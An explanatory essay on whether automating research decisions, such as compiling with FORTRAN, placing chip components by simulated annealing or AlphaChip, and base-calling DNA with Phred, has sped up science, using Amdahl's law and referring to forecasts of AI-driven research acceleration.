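# Whether automating human decisions has sped up engineering and science

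## What it means to automate a decision in research

Research and engineering projects require people to decide what a measurement shows, which of several thousand compounds deserves a closer look, what experiment to run next, and whether a result is good enough to rely on. Since the middle of the twentieth century, machines have taken over many of these decisions in fields as different as chip design, DNA sequencing and particle physics. Most of these changes saved somebody a good deal of time, but it is much less clear whether they made the fields move faster.

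Whether automating decisions has sped up engineering and science matters to people who forecast AI progress. If it has, AI systems that take over research decisions wholesale might do the same on a larger scale. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines the most dramatic version, a feedback loop in which AI systems do research that yields more capable AI systems, which then do better research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved up their forecast of AI that could replace a company's whole research staff to 2027, based on evidence that AI was already speeding up the work at one leading company. Earlier automation is one of the few sources of evidence outside AI for checking such forecasts.

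### Decisions, labour and calculation

A decision step is a point in a process where work waits until someone judges what the data show, what to do next or whether a result is acceptable. For example, a microbiologist who wants to isolate bacteria from soil spreads a diluted sample on plates of nutrient jelly, and a day or two later each plate carries dozens of colonies. Spreading the plates is manual labour. Multiplying the number of colonies by the dilution factor, to estimate how many bacteria the soil held, is calculation, and anyone who follows the rule gets the same number. Choosing which colonies to grow further, by looking at their colours, sizes and edges, is a decision step. Two competent people may choose differently, and the isolation can't continue until someone has chosen.

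A robot arm that spreads plates removes labour, but a person still has to decide which colonies to select. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that photographs the colonies and uses the images to guide the selection. It isolates 2,000 colonies an hour, more than twenty times the manual rate. Some of that gain surely comes from the robotics. The two effects are often hard to separate, because a machine that makes a decision is usually introduced together with one that does the work around it.

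A judgement becomes a calculation once someone writes it down as a rule that a computer can follow, so whether a step counts as a decision depends on how people did it before automation. Automating decisions is narrower than automation in general. *Automating the practice of science* (Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) defines automation as the use of technology for any task that scientists traditionally performed. Its examples include weather stations and fitness trackers, which mostly spare people the labour of collecting data.

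Engineers and scientists repeatedly make five kinds of decision. Engineers translate a specification into something that a computer can run or a factory can make, as when a programmer chooses the instructions that carry out a formula, or a chip designer decides where each component goes. Scientists interpret data, such as a trace, a photograph or a weather chart. They select candidates, keeping a few compounds out of many thousands. They choose the next experiment based on the last one. They also check results, for example by refereeing a proof or determining whether a design meets its specification.

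Some research decisions are far easier to automate than others. According to Musslick and colleagues, this depends on whether the inputs exist in a form a machine can use, whether the computation is tractable, how hard the hardware is to build, and whether anyone can state the goal precisely. Identifying a research question draws on colleagues' opinions, news and funding announcements, which are hard to put in a form a machine can use. Choosing between two scientific models may be hard to automate because the goal can come down to personal preference, which is hard to state precisely. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of current AI research systems, finds that literature search, drafting and coding have been fairly easy to automate, while validating results and rejecting weak directions have been harder. If this pattern holds, checking could become the main source of delay once the other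 steps are fast.

### Whether machines judge as well as experts

Speed would be worth little if the machine's judgements were much worse than the expert's. Psychologists have compared experts with statistical formulas for about a century, mostly on predictions about people, such as whether a prisoner will violate parole or a patient will respond to treatment. Paul Meehl's book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) gathered the 16 to 20 comparisons then available. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the expert or better, according to a passage quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Grove and Meehl later argued that the exception was really a tie, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996).

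In an early study in 1943, college counsellors predicted the grades of incoming students after reading their test scores, questionnaires and interview notes and talking to each of them. An equation using only an aptitude score and the high-school record roughly matched the counsellors for women and beat them for men. William Grove and colleagues later published a meta-analysis, in full in 2000, of 136 studies that compared experts with mechanical methods like this one. They counted only differences large enough to matter in practice, such as 60% correct against 50%. Grove and Meehl report that 64 studies favoured the mechanical method, 64 found the two about even and 8 favoured the experts, even though the experts had more information than the formula in most of the studies.

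Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, explains why the result is so regular, and his explanation also limits where it applies. Meehl's problems have a short list of possible outcomes and machine-readable data, and predictions are scored on their average success, so a formula built to maximise average success is almost bound to win. For open-ended questions, Meehl himself thought expertise indispensable. Even within medicine, formulas do not always have the advantage. A review of 41 studies, *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (2024), covered 124 comparisons of how well clinicians and prognostic models tell higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. The models did better in 31, the clinicians did better in 35, and 58 showed no significant difference. Nearly all the studies had a high risk of bias, so this too is weak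 evidence. A machine need not be less accurate than the expert it replaces, at least where the question is narrow and someone can score the answers, which is true of reading a trace but not of deciding what to study.

### Three meanings of "faster"

A claim that automation sped up a field can mean that one step takes less time, that the whole process delivers more, or that the field progresses sooner than it otherwise would have. These are easy to confuse. The step speedup is how many times faster one step becomes when a machine takes it over. The overall speedup is how many times faster the whole process delivers finished results. In the microbiologist's laboratory, the number of colonies isolated per hour measures the speed of the step, and the number of strains identified and described per month measures the speed of the process. Progress in the field might mean new antibiotics, and a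 laboratory could describe ten times as many strains without finding one.

When a large speedup in one step doesn't speed up the whole process much, the reason is usually a bottleneck, the step that limits overall output. Speeding up any other step adds little. If a laboratory can sequence only fifty strains a week, most of the colonies it isolates at 2,000 an hour will sit in the freezer unsequenced.

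Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a protein-engineering project that took six months with automated testing and feedback. Such a project usually took six to twelve months, so the overall speedup was between nothing and a factor of two. The six months included shipping delays. The project's researchers thought that better planning could cut the time to two months, and that continuous operation might cut it to one or two weeks, a speedup of roughly 15 to 50 times. The automated steps are much the same in all three cases, so the times differ only because of the waiting around those steps.

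### Amdahl's law

The method for calculating how much a bottleneck limits overall speed comes from computing. Amdahl (1967), writing at IBM, argued that computers with many processors working in parallel would fall short of expectations because part of every program has to run in sequence. The paper has no equations, and the formula now known as Amdahl's law was later derived from its argument.

Let p be the share of the original time that goes into the step a machine takes over, and let s be the step speedup. The rest of the work, 1 − p, takes as long as before. The automated part shrinks to p/s. Dividing the old total, which is 1, by the new total gives the overall speedup S:

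S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes ten weeks and the researchers spend six of them reading data, so p is 0.6. If software does the reading ten times faster, the reading takes 0.6 weeks, the other work still takes four, and the whole project takes 4.6. The overall speedup is 10/4.6, or about 2.2. If the software were a hundred times faster than the researchers, the overall speedup would be just under 2.5. Even instant reading would leave four weeks of other work, so speeding up this step cannot make the project more than 10/4 = 2.5 times faster. In general, the limit is 1/(1 − p).

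The example also shows how a bottleneck moves. Reading data used to take up most of the project, but after the tenfold speedup, the four weeks of work that didn't get faster make up 87% of it. Halving those four weeks would now raise the overall speedup from 2.2 to 3.8, while making the software another ten times faster would raise it only to about 2.5.

The remaining 40% in this example is also Amdahl's figure for the share of a computer's instructions used for housekeeping, or managing data. He thought a specialised machine might halve this share but was unlikely to cut it to a third, so he put the maximum speed at five to seven times the sequential rate. In the same paper, he conceded that engineers had overcome each earlier bottleneck, though nobody could easily foresee how. This matters for research too, because Amdahl's law gives the gain from speeding up one step while the others stay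 the same, and people who discover a new bottleneck have good reason to work on it.

The formula also assumes that the project stays the same, whereas researchers with faster tools often attempt something bigger. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) notes that John Gustafson raised this point about computers in 1988. The paper applies Amdahl's law to people working with AI and treats the novel part of a task as the share that resists speeding up. The formula further assumes that one step follows another. A laboratory with many projects can have one team reading data while another runs experiments, and its monthly output then depends only on the capacity of the slowest step. Speeding up any other step adds nothing, a result that economists have built into "weak-link" models of growth.

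With those caveats, the law is useful for checking large claims. Hebenstreit and colleagues estimate from a review of the literature that future AI could speed up the cognitive tasks of biomedical research by up to 100 times and the physical tasks by up to 25 times. But if a tenth of a project's time is spent waiting for cells to grow or animals to age, and nothing can shorten that wait, the whole project can't go more than ten times faster. The eight senior biomedical researchers they consulted doubted that AI would greatly speed up the design and running of experiments. All eight also named the time the scientific community needs to absorb new tools as a bottleneck.

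### The missing comparison

Measuring how much automation speeds up a single step is fairly easy, since researchers can time a person and a machine on the same data. Comparing a laboratory's output before and after automation is harder but still possible. No comparison can settle whether automation sped up a whole field, because nobody can observe how the same field would have progressed without it.

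A simple before-and-after comparison can overstate the effect of automating a decision because it also includes the effects of other changes. Computers usually became cheaper in the same years, which helped with simulation, storing and sharing data, and writing papers. Any of these could have raised a field's output by itself. Budgets often grew as well.

The same comparison can also err the other way, because research tends to get harder as a field matures. The standard example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a 2020 estimate by economists that keeping up that pace took about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Chip design became much more automated over the same decades, yet the pace only held steady. Perhaps the automation did little, or perhaps the industry would have needed far more than 18 times as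 many researchers without it. Nobody can tell which from transistor counts alone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the same point about AI, where research may need more automation just to keep progress at its current rate.

Even people with inside access run into this problem. Anthropic, a leading AI company, has set itself a two-part threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the automation of research must plausibly be the cause, rather than more computing power or other inputs. The evaluation group METR spent months investigating. Lifland and colleagues report that METR put progress at about twice the historical rate, would not have been surprised by anything from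 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence behind such judgements was open to several readings, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

CSET's *When AI Builds AI* points out that experts start from different assumptions about how research works, so more data may not end such disputes. Older cases have the advantage that their results are known. Fields automated different decisions in different decades, and some had cheap computers for years before they had a machine that could read their data, so timing can help show whether automation sped up the work. A jump in output soon after the machine arrives, starting in the laboratories that have one, is much better evidence of this than a rise over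 thirty years.

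## Turning specifications into code and chips

Programmers were among the first professionals to hand their own decisions to a computer. In the early 1950s, a physicist who wanted to solve an equation by computer needed someone to turn it into instructions for that particular model. One line of algebra might become a dozen instructions to fetch a number, multiply it by another and store the result. The programmer also chose a memory address for each number and wrote it into every instruction that used the number. John Backus, who later led the team behind IBM's FORTRAN language, was one of these programmers. In *Programming in America*, Backus (1976) recalled that they had only the problem and a machine manual to work from, and needed every trick they could think of to make a program fast enough to justify the cost of running it.

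Loops required the hardest decisions. To add up a thousand numbers, a program repeats the same few instructions, but the address they read from has to change on every pass. An index register is a small, fast store whose contents the machine adds to or subtracts from an address, so the program can step through a list by changing only the register. IBM's 704 computer had three index registers. Many programs could have used more, so the programmer had to decide which quantities to keep in the registers and when to copy them to memory and back. A bad choice inside a loop slowed every pass.

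Programming was expensive and slow. According to Backus's *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981), the programmers at a typical computer centre cost at least as much as the computer, and debugging took up a quarter to a half of the computer's time. Programming and debugging could therefore account for three-quarters of the cost of running the centre. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) reported that planning, writing and debugging the program usually took more than 90% of the time needed to solve a problem.

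### How FORTRAN replaced the programmer's choices

FORTRAN let people write formulas in something close to ordinary algebra. A compiler, a program that translates one language into another, then produced the machine instructions. Most programmers in 1954 doubted this could work well. They had seen earlier "automatic programming" systems make the computer five or ten times slower, and they regarded efficient coding as a creative skill.

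The 704 made the problem harder because it made inefficiency in translated programs easier to notice. Earlier computers did arithmetic on decimal fractions through subroutines so slow that nobody noticed other waste. The 704 had circuits for this arithmetic and did it about ten times faster. Backus and his team believed that customers might reject FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones. They treated the design of the language as the easy part and spent most of their effort on optimisation, which means rearranging a program so that it gives the same results in less time.

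For example, FORTRAN's compiler analysed the loops in the whole program to find where it could replace multiplication with addition when locating entries in a table of numbers. Suppose a table has 100 rows and the computer stores it column by column. The entry in row I and column J is then I + 100 × J places from a fixed starting point. A simple translator would do that multiplication every time the program used an entry, but a good programmer would notice that a loop moving along a row only needs to add 100 on each pass.

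The FORTRAN compiler dealt with the IBM 704's shortage of index registers in two stages. It first wrote a program for an imaginary 704 with unlimited index registers. It then simulated the program's flow, choosing branches at random with suitable weights, to estimate how often each section would run. Starting with the busiest sections, it fitted the program into the three real registers, so that most of the copying between registers and memory happened in sections that seldom ran. A human coder could in principle have done the same, but few would have had the patience.

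The compiler often astonished the people who wrote it by moving calculations out of loops and rearranging formulas in ways they wouldn't have thought of. Backus judged that no other compiler handled loops and tables as well until the middle or late 1960s. The team expected to finish in about six months but took more than two years. In *Automatic Programming*, Backus (1958) put the finished compiler at about 25,000 instructions and 18 person-years of work.

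### What happened to programming

In April 1957, IBM released FORTRAN to all sites with an IBM 704 computer. In one early trial, a programmer who had taken a one-day course wrote a job in four hours, using 47 statements. The compiler turned these into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The programmer thought coding the job by hand might have taken three days. Backus and colleagues warned that a single case chosen by a system's inventors is seldom a good measure of the system. Across a wider set of problems, they found that each FORTRAN statement replaced between 4 and 20 machine instructions, and that coding time seemed to fall by a similar factor.

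Figures from a customer, General Motors, are better evidence. George Ryckman supervised computer operations at its research laboratories when FORTRAN arrived. In *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks*, he reported that studies there found FORTRAN cut programming and coding effort by a factor of 5 to 10, but that the total cost of a typical programming job, counting people and computer time, fell by a factor of only 2.5.

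Amdahl's law accounts for the difference. Applied to cost instead of time, it gives an overall gain of 2.5 times if the part that became 5 to 10 times cheaper was originally two-thirds to three-quarters of the total. That is close to IBM's estimates of programming's share of the cost. The match is rough because the two companies didn't count exactly the same things, but it suggests that compiling and testing had already become a large part of the remaining cost.

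The laboratory's output grew by more than the saving on each program would explain, because engineers who had never learned machine code could now write their own programs. This took work off the 15 to 20 full-time programmers. Within eight months FORTRAN accounted for 40% of the 704's workload, and Ryckman estimated that the total workload was growing at least three times as fast as it would have otherwise. Other sites also adopted FORTRAN quickly. In an April 1958 survey of 26 installations, more than half used it for most of their problems. Better hardware is unlikely to explain such a rapid change, since these sites already had the same computer.

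Ryckman gave no figures on whether the extra computing produced more science or better cars. He did say that programs soon became larger and more complex, which made direct comparisons with the old method impossible. People used part of the saving to work on harder problems.

New bottlenecks appeared almost at once. The first FORTRAN could not compile parts of a program separately, so correcting one line meant recompiling the whole program. At General Motors this made programs of more than 300 to 400 statements too expensive to test, and the 704 often failed before a long program could finish. FORTRAN II, released in spring 1958, allowed separate compilation and largely removed the limit on size. But compiling was still slow. Backus and Heising (1964), in *FORTRAN*, describe a program that took 20 minutes to compile, including 10 minutes for an analysis that left the program unchanged.

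### Brooks's limit on better tools

In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986), who had managed one of IBM's largest software projects, argued that this kind of gain would run out. He divided the difficulty of software into an essential part, which is working out what the program should do and how its pieces fit together, and an accidental part, which is expressing that design in a form a machine can run. He credited high-level languages such as FORTRAN with at least a fivefold gain in productivity, the largest of any tool, but said they had removed only accidental difficulty. He predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold gain within a decade.

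The reasoning again follows Amdahl's law. Removing all the accidental work would bring a tenfold gain only if that work took up at least nine-tenths of the total effort. Brooks thought that by 1986 programmers already spent most of their time on design, so even a perfect tool for expressing designs would help only modestly.

The General Motors figures fit this well, since a 5- to 10-fold gain in coding cut total cost by a factor of only 2.5. But Brooks's argument that little gain remained depends on how much of the work was still accidental in 1986, which he judged rather than measured. The accidental share had clearly been large before compilers. If high-level languages made programmers five times as productive only by removing accidental work, that work must once have taken at least 80% of their effort.

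Brooks's distinction between essential and accidental difficulty is also easier to apply in hindsight. In 1954 many programmers would have called the efficient use of index registers an essential part of their craft, because it took ingenuity and they didn't believe a machine could do it. Once FORTRAN did it, the work looked clerical. If people call a difficulty accidental whenever a tool removes it, the claim that tools remove only accidental difficulty is true by definition.

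Like Amdahl's law, the argument assumes a fixed task, but FORTRAN changed who could write programs and which programs were worth writing. Brooks knew output could grow in other ways. He recommended buying software instead of writing it, and pointed out that using n copies of a program effectively multiplies its developers' productivity by n.

He was sceptical of artificial intelligence for a related reason. The hard thing about building software, he wrote, is "deciding what to say, not saying it." This is a good argument about compilers and the AI of 1986, but it sets no upper limit on the speedup from a system that also does some of the deciding, as AI systems that write whole programs now do. That limit depends on how much work is left to people, which nobody can infer from a distinction drawn for earlier tools.

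### From a description to a chip

Chip designers face a similar translation problem, and their result must also fit on a flat surface. A digital chip consists of logic gates, small circuits that each perform a simple operation, such as outputting a 1 only when both inputs are 1. Designers once chose and connected the gates themselves. By about 1990 they were switching to describing how data should move between the chip's registers at each tick of its clock. This register-transfer-level (RTL) description looks much like a computer program.

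Logic synthesis software turns the RTL description into gates. Suppose a signal should be on when A and B are both on, or when A and C are both on. A literal translation takes three gates. The software can apply a rule to rewrite this as "A, and either B or C", which takes two. It applies many such rules, then picks gates from a library that lists the size, speed and power consumption of each, balancing these to meet the designer's targets. As with a compiler, the designer specifies the behaviour and the software determines how to produce it.

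The next decision is placement, or where each component goes. Shorter wires make a chip faster, but components packed too closely leave no room for the wires between them. Routing then gives each wire a path that avoids the others. Before placement, engineers may have to partition a large circuit, dividing it among several chips so that few signals cross between them. There are too many possible arrangements to try them all, and no known method finds the best one in a reasonable time.

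### Simulated annealing

One simple approach is to start with any layout, swap two components, and keep the swap if it helps. This usually gets stuck, because a layout may need two or three changes to improve, the first of which makes it worse, and a program that accepts only improvements will never make that first change.

Simulated annealing gets round this by accepting some bad swaps on purpose. Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983), in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, took the idea from metals and crystals, which form a more regular structure if they cool slowly. The program gives every layout a cost C, based for example on the length and crowding of its wires, and has a "temperature" T, which is just a number that controls how tolerant it is. It then repeats these steps:

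1. Propose a swap of two components chosen at random.
2. Compute the change in cost, ΔC.
3. If ΔC is zero or negative, accept the swap. If it is positive, accept the swap with probability exp(−ΔC/T).
4. After many swaps, lower T slightly and continue, stopping when the program accepts hardly any more.

Suppose a swap lengthens the wiring from 500 to 504 millimetres, so ΔC is 4. When T is 10, the program accepts the swap with probability exp(−0.4), or about 67%. The probability falls to exp(−2), or about 14%, when T is 2, and to about 0.03% when T is 0.5. Early on, when T is high, the program therefore tries very different layouts and determines which groups of components belong together, while later it makes only small repairs.

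Kirkpatrick and colleagues at IBM tried dividing a microprocessor of about 5,000 gates between two chips. A random division needed about 3,000 connecting pins on each chip. Accepting only improvements cut this to about 700, and simulated annealing cut it to 353 on one chip and 321 on the other. They also rearranged 98 chips on a module from an IBM mainframe, which took 250,000 attempted swaps and 12 minutes of computing. The new layout had about 30% less peak congestion and about 10% less estimated wire length than the one IBM's designers had used.

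The new layout may not have been better. The designers had crowded the centre of the module, probably to keep the chips with the tightest timing requirements close to the others. The program scored layouts by total wire length and congestion, with no special weight for those chips. Such a score is a proxy, an easily measured substitute for the result people want. Some of the apparent gain may have come from ignoring something the designers cared about.

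*Global Wiring by Simulated Annealing* (1983) compared annealing with other routing software. It found that annealing did better than conventional methods on both artificial and real designs, and used the results as a standard for judging faster methods. In their own routing experiment, Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that every method they tried cut the peak density of wires by more than 45% from a random arrangement. The best version of annealing cut it by 57%, so even cruder automated methods achieved most of that reduction.

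### The cost of designing a chip

The chip industry estimated the savings from such tools in its joint forecast, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). ITRS's *Design* (2001) estimated that designing a chip for a handheld organiser cost about $15 million and would have cost $342 million without the improvements in design technology since 1993. ITRS's *Design* (2011) put the cost of the hardware design of a chip for a portable consumer device at $25.7 million, compared with about $7.7 billion without the improvements.

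These costs come from a model that divides the number of gates in a chip by the number one designer can complete in a year, then multiplies by the yearly cost of a designer and the designer's software. At the 1990 rate of 4,000 gates a year, the 2001 chip, with 3 million gates, would have taken 750 designer-years, and at the 2001 rate of 91,000 it took 33. Everything else is the same in both cases, so the cost falls by the same factor as the rate rises.

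The larger figure is therefore what it would have cost to design a modern chip with old methods, which no company would have done. ITRS itself says the alternative to prohibitive cost would have been chips with less valuable content. The model also leaves out any gains from automation before 1990, because its baseline for that year already included RTL design.

The list of improvements includes much more than automated decisions. ITRS estimates that productivity rose from 4,000 gates per designer-year in 1990 to 1.2 million in 2009, a factor of 300. Multiplying its estimates for similar improvements gives the following breakdown:

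| Improvement | Gain in gates per designer-year |
|---|---|
| Reusing ready-made blocks of circuitry | about 18 times |
| Automated placement and routing in the design team, integrated layout tools, and verification tools | about 3 times |
| Filling chips with many identical processors | 2 times |
| Engineers who take a block through every stage | about 1.6 times |
| Describing designs at a level above RTL | 1.6 times |

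Most of the modelled gain comes from reusing designs, much as Brooks recommended for software. Automation probably helped indirectly, since a circuit block is easier to reuse if software can place it in a new layout. Still, the famous cost chart is poor evidence that automated layout alone made chip design hundreds of times cheaper.

The model's inputs are also uncertain. A Japanese working group's estimate of productivity in 1999 was 6 to 12 times higher than the model's. Semico's *DAC 2011* (2011) reported complaints at an industry conference that the chart was based on one company's figures for one design, though Semico sells its own cost reports and so had an interest in the complaint.

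Even if the model is roughly right, teams did not finish their chips much sooner. The number of transistors that fit on a chip was growing faster than the number engineers could put to good use. The roadmap calls this the design productivity gap. If a chip can hold twice as many transistors but each engineer can design only 40% more, a company has to hire more engineers, fill the space with repeated circuits, or leave some capacity unused. Better design tools mostly helped teams keep up with the growth in chip size. Between the 2001 and 2011 examples, the number of gates rose about 16-fold, while the modelled effort rose from 33 to about 41 designer-years.

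Under the industry's targets in the 2001 edition, each designer's yearly output would rise from 1.2 million transistors to 117 million by 2016, roughly a hundredfold, while the time to design a new chip would fall only from 12 months to 9. The main benefit was a much more capable chip on a similar schedule, which may well be faster progress in the sense that matters to customers.

Checking the design became a larger part of the work. Software can generate gates quickly, but someone has to check that the chip does what its designers intended before the factory makes it, because a mistake can mean paying for new manufacturing masks. By 2001, microprocessor teams had twice as many verification engineers as designers. In 2011, after a decade of better verification tools, ITRS described verification as a bottleneck that had reached "crisis proportions". It also attributed 80% or more of the cost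 of developing some chip-based systems to software.

### The dispute over Google's chip placement

*A Graph Placement Methodology for Fast Chip Design*, published in *Nature* in 2021 by Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, describes a Google program that learns to lay out chips by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. The program, which Google later named AlphaChip, places a chip's large blocks, mostly memories, one at a time. Conventional software then places the small components. The score is based on estimated wire length, congestion and density. The program trains on other designs first, so it does not start each new one from scratch.

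The paper reported that its method produced chip layouts as good as or better than those of human experts in under six hours, while engineers could take months. Google used the method for its own AI chips. If the result holds, it is a very large speedup for this step of chip design.

The critics' main objection was that human experts were the wrong comparison. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego rebuilt the parts of the method that Google had not released. They reported in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) that simulated annealing often achieved a better score than Google's method, and that a commercial tool generally produced better finished layouts. They also found that the score was a weak guide to the quality of the finished layout, and that Google's software had benefited from starting positions supplied by a commercial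 tool. Igor Markov, who worked for the design-software company Synopsys, published a longer critique that questioned the original comparisons and criticized the lack of public data.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego group had not pre-trained the system on earlier designs, a step central to the method. They said the group had also used about a twentieth as many processes to gather experience and half as many graphics processors, stopped training too soon, and tested on outdated kinds of chip. They pointed to Google's continued use of AlphaChip in later generations of its hardware. *Nature* re-examined the original paper and published an addendum in 2024, leaving the results in place.

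A test without the practice stage can't show that the full method fails, and a company is unlikely to keep using a tool for several generations if its layouts are bad. But adoption doesn't show that the tool beats well-tuned annealing given the same computing time. Settling that would require comparing the finished layouts from a fully trained AlphaChip and carefully tuned alternatives on the same modern designs. Outsiders would find such a test hard to run because Google's most relevant designs are proprietary.

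Whichever side of the dispute is right, a machine can place blocks much faster than a person, since annealing and commercial tools, like AlphaChip, work in hours. AlphaChip's advantage over older automation is probably somewhat better layouts rather than speed. A project that saves months on placement still has to verify the design.

AI has since spread to other stages of chip design. Synopsys and its competitor Cadence sell tools that use machine learning to search the many settings of their layout software. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to improve programs, had found a way to simplify an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming Google chip, and that the change passed the usual checks. Goldie and Mirhoseini left to found Ricursive Intelligence, which raised $300 million in January 2026 to automate chip design more broadly. That investment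 isn't evidence that projects have become shorter, and a better circuit or layout doesn't by itself show how much sooner a company can deliver a chip.

### Why these decisions were easy to automate

Compilers and layout tools start from a formal input, such as a FORTRAN program or an RTL description, that specifies in a language with fixed rules what the result has to do. Engineers can therefore design the software to make only changes that preserve this behaviour, and it doesn't have to infer what the designer meant.

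Two programs or two chip layouts are also easy to compare, by timing the programs or adding up the length of wire in the layouts. This allowed Kirkpatrick and colleagues to try 250,000 swaps in 12 minutes. Annealing would have been impractical if each swap had required an engineer's opinion or a finished chip. The software only had to match or beat what people could manage in the time they had, not find the best possible answer.

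Chip design was easier to automate throughout than software. Brooks pointed out that a chip is a layered, flat object whose geometry reflects its essential structure, whereas software has no natural shape. A layout program can therefore measure something close to what a chip designer cares about, such as wire length and congestion, though the timing of IBM's module and the argument over AlphaChip's score show that these measures can mislead. Running time covers much less of what makes a program good.

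Neither kind of tool helps much until someone has written the formal description. Brooks called deciding precisely what to build the hardest part of a software project, because customers usually can't say what they want until they have tried a version of it. A compiler can reduce the work of producing a new version, but the customer still needs time to use it and find out what is wrong.

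## Reading DNA and deciding what to sequence next

Laboratory measurements are noisy, unlike programs or chip descriptions, so someone has to decide what they show. In the 1990s, people sequencing DNA had to decide which letters a machine's output represented and which parts of the DNA to sequence again. Between about 1998 and 2001, software took over most of the first decision and much of the second, as the Human Genome Project, an international public effort to sequence human DNA, grew rapidly.

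### From a gel to a coloured trace

DNA is a chain of units called bases, which come in four kinds, written A, C, G and T. The human genome has about three billion of them, but the machines of the 1990s could read only 500 to 1,000 in a row. They used a method that Frederick Sanger developed in the 1970s. An enzyme copies a DNA fragment many times, always starting from the same place, and each copy stops when the enzyme happens to add a modified base. This produces strands of every length. Dyes in four colours mark which kind of base each strand ends with.

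A technician loads the mixture at the top of a slab of gel, and an electric field pulls the strands down through it, the shortest ones fastest. Near the bottom, a laser makes the dyes glow and detectors record the colours. Software turns the record into a trace, a graph with one coloured curve for each kind of base. In an ideal trace the peaks are evenly spaced and don't overlap, so anyone could read the sequence by noting the colour of each peak from left to right.

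Real traces are messier. *Base-Calling of Automated Sequencer Traces Using Phred. I. Accuracy Assessment* (Ewing, Hillier and colleagues, 1998) explains that the first 50 or so peaks are noisy and unevenly spaced. Peaks near the end blur together, partly because one more base hardly changes the mass of a long strand. In between, a strand can fold back on itself and travel faster than its length would suggest. Its peak then arrives early and may merge with a neighbour, so two Cs in a row can look like a single C.

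The machines came with software that made a first guess at the bases. The standard program, from the manufacturer Applied Biosystems (ABI), wrote an N where it couldn't identify the base. To catch the remaining errors, laboratories read each stretch of DNA several times from overlapping fragments, and another program assembled these "reads" into a longer sequence. Where the reads differed, either enough of them had to match to override the error, or someone had to judge from the original traces which read was right.

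Laboratories also reduced this work by trimming the unreliable ends of reads, but this threw away usable data. According to *Base Qualities Help Sequencing Software* (1998), a commentary from the Sanger Centre, a large British sequencing laboratory, better display programs made editing much easier, but it remained a significant bottleneck. Skilled labour is also listed as a bottleneck in the description of a US government grant to the University of Washington, in the database Grantome. The grant funded work on a program called Phred, with the eventual aim of removing people from data processing altogether.

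### How Phred reads a trace

Phred works through each trace in four phases:

1. It predicts where the peaks should be. Strands arrive at fairly regular intervals over short stretches, so Phred finds the most regular stretch, fits a wave to it, and extends the pattern in both directions while adjusting the spacing slightly.
2. It finds the peaks that are actually there, ignoring humps that are much smaller than the ones before them.
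3. It matches observed peaks to predicted positions, starting with the obvious cases. For the rest, it looks for the best overall match, taking into account the size of each peak and how far it has shifted. Phred penalises late peaks more than early ones, because a folded strand travels faster than expected but strands shouldn't travel slower.
4. It checks the leftover peaks and inserts any that clearly represent a missed base.

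Suppose Phred predicts bases at positions 100, 112, 124 and 136 but finds only three peaks: an A near 100, a broad C around 118 and a T near 136. If the C peak is large enough, Phred splits it in two and reads the sequence as ACCT, much as a person looking at the same peak would.

Ewing and colleagues described Phred as a "complex, somewhat inelegant rule-based procedure", which they had refined by trial and error. It took less than half a second per trace. They tested it on DNA from three laboratories, using stretches whose finished sequence was available for comparison. Phred made 39% to 52% fewer errors than ABI's software, depending on the data. The comparison counted every N as an error, which penalized ABI's program because it wrote N more often. Ewing and colleagues calculated that Phred would still have made fewer errors overall if ABI's program had guessed a base instead of writing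 N and been right three-quarters of the time.

### Why the error estimate mattered more than speed

Halving the number of errors would not by itself have let people stop checking. If nobody knows where the remaining errors are, an editor still has to look everywhere. Phred also estimated the probability that each base was wrong, which told editors what they could safely ignore. Ewing and Green (1998), in *Base-Calling of Automated Sequencer Traces Using Phred. II. Error Probabilities*, converted this probability, P, into a quality score:

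Q = −10 log₁₀(P)

If a base has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, log₁₀(0.01) is −2, so its score is 20, usually written Q20. A 1 in 1,000 chance gives Q30. Each extra 10 points means a tenfold lower chance of error. A 500-base read would average five errors if every base scored Q20, and half an error if every base scored Q30.

Phred scores each base using the part of the trace around it. It measures how evenly the peaks are spaced, how large any unexplained peaks are compared with the ones it used, and how far away the nearest blurred peak is. To turn these measurements into error probabilities, Ewing and Green ran the program on DNA with a known sequence and counted how often it was wrong for each combination of values. They put the results in a lookup table with 2,011 lines.

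An error estimate can be accurate on average and still be useless to an editor. Ewing and Green gave the example of a million bases with 10,000 errors. A program that gives every base a 1% chance of error is correct, but it doesn't show an editor where to look. A better program might split the bases into one half with 9,000 errors and another with 1,000. Phred did this well. In two test sets not used to build the table, it identified about 65% of the usable bases as a group with less than one error per thousand.

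The predicted error rates were also close to the real ones, although the highest scores were somewhat less reliable. Some errors got high scores, mostly where two identical peaks had merged without disturbing the spacing or where a peak was missing. People also found the merged peaks hard to spot.

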